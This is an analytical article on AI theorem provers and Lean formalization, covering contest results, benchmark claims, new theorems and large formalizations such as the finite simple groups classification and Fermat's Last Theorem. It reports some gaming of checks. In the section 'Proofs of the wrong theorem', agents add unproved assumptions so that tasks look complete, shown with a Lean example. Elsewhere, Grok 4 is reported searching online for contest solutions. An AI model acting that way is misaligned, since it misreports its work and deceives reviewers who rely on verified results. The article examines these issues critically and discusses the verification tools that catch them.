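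The most technical complaint was about `native_decide`, a tactic used in the proofs of problems 3 and 4. It compiles and runs a calculation, and Lean accepts the result without a full check by the kernel. This adds an axiom to the three standard ones, so the reader also has to trust Lean's compiler. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, read each use and found it correct. Myers argued that a proof is informal if a person has to review it, whatever language it is written in. Achim said that Harmonic could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance.

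There is no reason to doubt that Aristotle solved the five problems. But Harmonic advertised proofs that nobody would need to read, and an expert had to read parts of these two proofs.

### Full marks in 2026

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai in July 2026, seven of the 666 contestants earned a perfect score of 42. AI entries from Huawei and RedNote, the Chinese social media company, also scored 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The organisers gave the companies the problems after the students had finished, set a deadline, and graded the solutions themselves. These rules addressed much of what had gone wrong the year before. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, adds that RedNote's model was the lightest in its family and that the company promised to release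 it openly.

AxiomProver solved all six problems in Lean. Harmonic and Google DeepMind don't seem to have announced a result.

Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to AxiomProver and to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored the full 42 points. The general models reportedly cost between $20 and $51 each. Menlo has invested in Axiom, which may be why Das could use a prover that isn't available to the public. Any bias would presumably favour Axiom, so its competitors' full marks are more believable than its own. It is unclear who graded the prose proofs.

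AI models can now reach a gold-medal score at the IMO for very little money. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Ara Khan describes running eight models on the 2026 problems through Cline's coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42. Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for about $17, whereas in Das's test it reportedly scored 42 for $51. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, scored 30 for 12 cents, one point above the gold cutoff. Two AI models graded the anonymised proofs, and a third settled their disagreements. If DeepSeek's grade was two points too high, it missed gold, but a near-gold score would still have cost only 12 cents.

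### AxiomProver at the 2025 Putnam

Axiom received the Putnam problems from an official proctor on December 6, 2025, as each half of the exam began. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. The company first announced nine, apparently because it included a proof finished after the deadline. Later publicity, including Madrona's page, gives the score as "a perfect 120/120".

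AxiomProver solved all twelve Putnam problems in Lean but only eight within the time limit, as Axiom says clearly in its own post, so the full total isn't a Putnam score in the usual sense. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, and by Hong's account the best student that year scored 110. Hong also told Madrona that AxiomProver was the first formal system to beat the informal ones, since the best off-the-shelf model, from DeepSeek, had scored 103. That is true only if the four late proofs count. Solving all twelve was still a remarkable result for a company that had started work that summer.

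The solving times that Axiom published with the proofs can't measure how long passed between receiving a problem and solving it. Axiom lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5 but counts both as solved during the exam, whose second session lasts only 180 minutes. It lists 112 minutes for B4 but counts it as solved late. Perhaps the figures add up the work of agents running in parallel, or leave out failed attempts. Axiom hasn't explained them, so they aren't a reliable way to compare AxiomProver's speed with another system's.

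Axiom also has not said who wrote the Lean statements. It checked the proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a finished proof with the original statement, and anyone can repeat this check.

Axiom's competitors caught up quickly. On December 19, Zheng announced that Seed Prover 1.5, a closed system from ByteDance, had proved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems in nine hours. On January 20, Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that an open-source agent had solved all 12. The agent was built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, with no specially trained prover. By then people had been discussing the problems online for weeks, which can spoil a test if a system looks up the solutions. One user saw the general model Grok 4 searching the web for solutions after the 2025 Olympiad. There is no sign that Numina's agent did this, but Axiom's first eight proofs remain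 the least likely of these results to have been contaminated by online solutions.

### What is easy for people and long in Lean

The lengths of the proofs are more informative than the times. The table combines Axiom's figures with its mathematicians' comments on the problems.

| Problem | Minutes | Tokens | Lines of Lean | How people at Axiom saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 million | 652 | No comment |
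| A2 | 185 | 6 million | 556 | The key inequality is obvious from a graph |
| A4 | 107 | 8 million | 960 | They found constructions only for small cases |
| A5 | 518 | 9.1 million | 2,054 | The argument takes a couple of paragraphs |
| A6 | 259 | 16 million | 588 | It defeated nearly everyone |
| B4 | 112 | 249,000 | 1,061 | One picture explains it |

A6, which nearly everyone at Axiom failed to solve, has a shorter proof than A1. A5's proof is the longest of the twelve, although the mathematicians and AxiomProver started from the same natural idea.

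A5 asks which patterns of rises and falls fit the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 3, the pattern "up, down" fits two orderings, 1 3 2 and 2 3 1, while "up, up" fits only 1 2 3. One way to count the orderings that fit a pattern is to cut each one at its largest number. The numbers on the left and right can then be arranged independently, so one chooses which numbers go left, counts the arrangements on each side, and multiplies. A mathematician would accept this argument in a few sentences. In Lean, the prover has to define the cut, handle the cases where the largest number is at one end and a side is empty, and show that the count includes every ordering exactly once.

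AxiomProver's approach to A4 was the better one. The problem asks for the smallest size at which 2,025 matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours. (Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result.) AxiomProver represented each matrix by a direction in three-dimensional space, so it needed 2,025 directions in which only neighbours are perpendicular. Most of the Lean proof checks that such directions exist, a step that Axiom's mathematicians would have called intuitive.

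Axiom says it doesn't know what makes a problem hard for a machine. Its examples suggest that Lean proofs get long where people would normally rely on a picture or the word "clearly". Those steps are also a weak point in human proofs, because people rarely check what seems obvious.

### Verina and verified code

Axiom and Harmonic both want to sell software verification, so they also quote scores on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. A system may have to write a program, write a specification for it, or prove that the program meets the specification. Testers can set these separately or together, and writing only the proof, with the program and specification supplied, is a much narrower task than doing all three.

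Madrona reports that AxiomProver scored 98.93% and "leading alternatives" scored 11–12%. It doesn't name the alternatives or say which of the tasks they had to do, how many attempts they had, or whether they could see Lean's error messages. Such details can account for a very large gap. On a different benchmark, a general model scored below 10% in a single attempt and 70% with LEAP.

The comparison also leaves out Harmonic, Axiom's closest competitor, which reports 96.8% for Aristotle, or 183 of the 189 tasks. Axiom's figure doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 189, since 187 would be 98.94%. It does match 185 out of 187, so Axiom may have excluded two tasks, perhaps because they were faulty. On these numbers the two companies are only a few tasks apart, and without dates and settings even their order is uncertain, so buyers have good reason to ignore the 11–12% figure.

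### What contests can still measure

The Olympiad didn't separate the leading systems well even before they all got full marks. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Harmonic each solved the same number of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* attributes this to the problems themselves, since five needed nothing that existing models hadn't already shown and the sixth needed nearly every skill at once. A year later the leading systems tied again, with perfect scores of 42. Another perfect score can't show which of them is stronger, or whether any of them can choose a useful definition or work on a question that may have no answer.

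Myers thinks easy contests are still worth running. In Zhao's thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (2026), Myers suggests giving each system many independent attempts at every problem, then recording how often it finds each known approach and how long it takes. This would separate a system that always succeeds from one that got lucky, which a single published proof can't do. He also sees geometry as a test of generality, because a system that can solve B1, a problem about circles, without a geometry engine, as AxiomProver did, may also handle other subjects that Mathlib covers thinly.

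Lean proofs make contest scores easier to trust, though they don't raise them. Medallists, coordinators or other AI models graded the prose solutions. With a Lean proof, a reader needs to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement, as a mathematician wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. That saves little effort on a two-page Olympiad solution, for which trained graders and marking schemes already exist, but it would save far more on a long proof that few people are qualified to referee.

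The time and money needed for this assurance are harder to establish. The prose models finished five of the 2025 Olympiad problems in two sessions totalling nine hours. Five months later, Seed Prover 1.5 needed 16.5 hours for the first problem alone. AxiomProver and the general models all scored 42 in Das's 2026 test, but only the general models' costs seem to have been reported, so the cost of getting the same answers in Lean is unknown.

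## New theorems and the formalization of long proofs

Contest problems have known solutions, but mathematicians also want new proofs and want to be sure that long existing ones are correct. AI provers have settled some open problems, most of them fairly small. They have progressed much faster at formalizing long proofs. A 25,000-line translation into Lean was notable in September 2025, and thirteen months later Axiom published one of 43 million lines.

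### New theorems

AxiomProver's first results on open conjectures came in early 2026. It proved a statement in number theory that a geometry theorem by Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron depended on. It also proved a conjecture by Leonid Fel about numerical semigroups, which are sets of whole numbers like the amounts one can pay with coins of 3 and 5. The gaps in that set are 1, 2, 4 and 7, and Fel's formula relates such gaps to algebraic features of the set. Both proofs are public, and wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026), a page of personal notes, gives the commands for downloading them.

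People chose both problems. Chen and Gendron had also isolated the exact statement they needed, which is often a large part of the work. For Fel's conjecture, AxiomProver started from a description in ordinary language and wrote the Lean statement and the proof.

In November 2025 Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 on Paul Erdős's list, but Erdős had posed the problem in more than one form, and the Lean version was an easier one. On problem 728, GPT-5.2 found the argument and Aristotle turned it into a formal proof. Similarly, on a finite version of the Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction, Google's AlphaEvolve found a construction, Gemini Deep Think proved that it works, and AlphaProof formalized a proof in Lean. These successes reveal little about how often such attempts fail. The Erdős study by Chaudhuri is a better guide, since its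 agent settled only about one problem in forty.

### Gauss and the sphere-packing dispute

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and its strong form also bounds the error in the estimate. Math Inc says its Gauss system wrote most of the statements and proofs in a Lean version of the strong form, which is about 25,000 lines long and took a few weeks. People supplied scaffolding and reviewed the key lemmas. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc said that people had written the blueprint, though language models wrote some of its informal proofs. Jason Rute asked whether anyone had also split up lemmas when Gauss got stuck. That would be substantial help, because working out how to split a hard lemma can be most of the mathematical work.

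The next project was harder. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the E8 lattice is the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions, filling π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. The proof uses a method of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, in which any function that meets certain conditions gives an upper bound on the density of any packing. Viazovska found a function whose bound equals the density of E8.

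Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan began formalizing this proof in March 2024. By early 2026 their team had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the statement of the main theorem. They had not yet formalized some hard steps, such as integrals along paths that touch a line where the function is undefined. Gauss completed all the remaining steps in five days, as Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*. According to Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the team had expected this work to take another six months.

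Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional result in two weeks, working from the original paper and searching the literature for anything else it needed. It could presumably also draw on the code for dimension 8, since the two proofs use similar techniques.

Hariharan's team was unhappy. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Hariharan recalls that Math Inc shared some results in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped communicating, leaving the team unsure whether the company was still working on the project. The team had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis, and Gauss finished that part too. "It was our project," Hariharan said. Poiroux replied that Math Inc was a very small team, that it had concentrated on improving Gauss, and that "in the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences." He promised more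 care in future. The two sides now work together, and Poiroux is a co-author of the team's paper.

Better communication would have spared the student, but the two sides also wanted different things. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. A proof that few people can read helps little with either. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss repeated itself, introduced many small definitions that it barely used, and wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long. It also proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. The team is still working out how closely the result follows the proof they had planned.

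### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite group describes the symmetries of something, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 families of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Most of the proof's 15,000 pages go into showing that nothing is missing from the list. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one gap remained until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with another 1,221 pages.

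Axiom opened a Slack channel for the project on October 1, 2026. Its staff turned the literature into a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and from October 2 dozens of agents claimed tasks through GitHub. Some agents broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed an unproved theorem could hand it to another. On October 10 the team announced that the agents had proved that the Monster group is simple.

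Machine Heart reports that progress then nearly stopped. On October 13 the agents produced code all day but completed only one milestone, because the remaining tasks were too big and contained many hidden unsolved problems. Axiom split them into smaller tasks and had agents explain how the pieces would combine to prove the theorem they needed. Lean had also become a bottleneck, since changing one basic theorem could force it to recheck everything that depended on it. Engineers built a shared cache so agents could reuse results Lean had already checked. The finished project has 2.05 million declarations, and its final theorem contains no `sorry`.

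### Proofs of the wrong theorem

The agents' habit of adding unproved assumptions did the most damage early on. Here is how it could happen with one of the first steps of the classification. An involution is an element that undoes itself when applied twice, and the task is to show that every finite simple group contains one, unless all its elements commute:

```lean
theorem has_involution (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G]
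    (hG : ∃ a b : G, a * b ≠ b * a) :
    ∃ t : G, orderOf t = 2 := by
  sorry
```

An agent might submit this:

```lean
theorem has_involution (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G]
    (hG : ∃ a b : G, a * b ≠ b * a) (h2 : 2 ∣ Nat.card G) :
    ∃ t : G, orderOf t = 2 :=
  exists_prime_orderOf_dvd_card' 2 h2
```

The agent has replaced the `sorry` with a valid proof, but it has also added `h2`, the assumption that G has an even number of elements. This lets Cauchy's theorem finish the proof in one line. Without the assumption, the proof needs the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose own proof is 255 pages long.

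`#print axioms` can't reveal the problem, because `h2` is part of the statement and not an axiom. Any later theorem that uses `has_involution` has to prove `h2` or assume it too, so the gap can move up through the project while every task looks finished. This is why Axiom had to delete so much code and reorganise the work. AXLE or SafeVerify can catch such a change if somebody sets the statement in advance, but in this project agents wrote many of the intermediate statements as they went.

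### The gap in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

Translating the literature also exposed mistakes in it. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and missing conditions. In one lemma, Aschbacher and Smith equated two quantities, but agents found a group for which they differ. Changing the equation to an inequality repaired the lemma, but later arguments relied on the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

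The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that a group G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G). Here C(t) is the set of elements that commute with t, and O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements (normal subgroups are the ones used to break a group into smaller groups).

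The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form an unbalanced group G. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps the first two cards. Twelve rearrangements commute with t, and O(C(t)) consists of the three that rotate the last three cards and leave the first two in place. O(G) contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing, so it does not contain all of O(C(t)). The theorem classifies unbalanced groups, which lets mathematicians identify a whole group from a small part of it.

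Axiom had started from John Walter's 1986 proof. Walter applied an operation to the groups in a certain family and assumed that the resulting simple groups would belong to the same family. Agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group built from 2 × 2 matrices. Applying the operation to it produces PSL₂(7), which Walter's family excludes. The theorem was still true, but this step needed a new argument.

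According to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), switching to a more recent proof of the classification would have added a lot of new material. Axiom instead consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians who had worked on the original proof. The mathematicians worked out a new route based on a theory Solomon published in 1976. AxiomProver then proved the result this route needed, "Preservation of simple tops".

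Huxiu celebrates this as the first time an AI system has acted as a co-discoverer at the highest level of pure mathematics. AxiomProver did prove something new, but experts supplied the idea. Machine Heart also reports that after the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route to the classification that doesn't use the new theorem.

Axiom also began the 24 days with other people's work. About 1.2 million lines came from a project called Qiuzhen-CFSG, almost certainly the one led from Qiuzhen College at Tsinghua University and described by 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Between January and August 2026, the Tsinghua team's AI system formalized four theorems near the start of the classification, including Feit–Thompson, in 994,000 lines. Those lines are under 3% of Axiom's total, but much of the rest depends on the theorems they cover. In September one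 of the Tsinghua researchers still thought a complete formalization was a very long way off.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and a general model

Anthropic had already formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August, using a general research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 rather than a specialized prover. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running on the model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics.

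The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, so agents can see what still needs a proof. It also stores each statement separately from its proof, which should make it harder for an agent to add an extra assumption unnoticed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before an agent tried to prove it, and caught several false ones.

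This is bad news for the start-ups, because a general model using an open platform completed the kind of long formalization that is Math Inc's main business and Axiom's best advertisement. Axiom's project was larger, drew on a more scattered literature and needed real repairs, but it came two months later and used several models that Axiom hasn't named. Nothing published about the project shows that it needed a specialised prover.

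The cost of formalizing long proofs may still protect specialists for a while. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, and Anthropic hasn't said how much it cost. Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years for his own formalization of the theorem, wonders in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, whether Anthropic spent more. But smaller projects already look cheap. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions.

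### Size, review and reuse

| Project | System | Time | Lines of Lean | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | Gauss | A few weeks | 25,000 | Human-written blueprint |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Gauss | 5 days | 60,000 | Blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Gauss | 2 weeks | 120,000 | The original paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days | 13 million | Published proofs, with 106 files adapted from earlier projects |
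| Finite simple groups | AxiomProver | 24 days | 43.1 million | Plan with 108 milestones, and 1.2 million reused lines |
| Stacks Project | Axiom's agents | Unconfirmed | 16 million | A 7,500-page reference work |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics these projects contain. Math Inc's sphere-packing code shrank from 500,000 lines at its peak to about 200,000 and still proved the same theorems. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate. Axiom wrote about 2,900 lines for each page of the classification, while the Tsinghua team wrote about 960 for each page it formalized. Some pages need more detail than others, but part of the difference is probably style. Huxiu points out that Axiom's code is now bigger than the Linux kernel, which is a drawback because people have to check and maintain it.

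How much of a project a reviewer needs to read depends on its purpose. For Fermat, a reviewer needs to read only one line. A program confirmed that the final statement matches the one already in Mathlib, and Buzzard compiled the code and ran the same check. Even if an intermediate lemma is stated oddly, the final theorem is still proved. The classification also has one final theorem, but to understand it a reader has to check the definitions of all the groups on the list, and so far Axiom can cite only its own assessment. For sphere packing in dimension 8, the people working on the formalization wrote the main statement and its definitions themselves, before Gauss was used.

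Axiom's Lean version of the Stacks Project needs the most review. Johan de Jong started the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry, in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to it. Axiom released the Lean version on November 4 as a library for other people's proofs, so a mistake in the statement of any theorem could mislead whoever uses it. Each Lean declaration carries the permanent tag of the passage it translates, which makes comparison easy, but there are thousands of theorems to compare.

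Reviewers also have to trust Lean. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Such bugs are a good reason to use more than one checker, and Anthropic ran its proof through two independent ones.

AI projects have been quick to build on earlier Lean code. Gauss used the sphere-packing team's files, Claude adapted files from Buzzard's project, and Axiom incorporated the Tsinghua code. The code that AI systems produce is harder for people to build on. The Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 cores, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib wouldn't accept it in its present form. Buzzard thinks the code is robust enough to build on, but he is continuing his own project. He promised his funder to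 add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic formalized an older proof, and Buzzard doubts that it will do either job.
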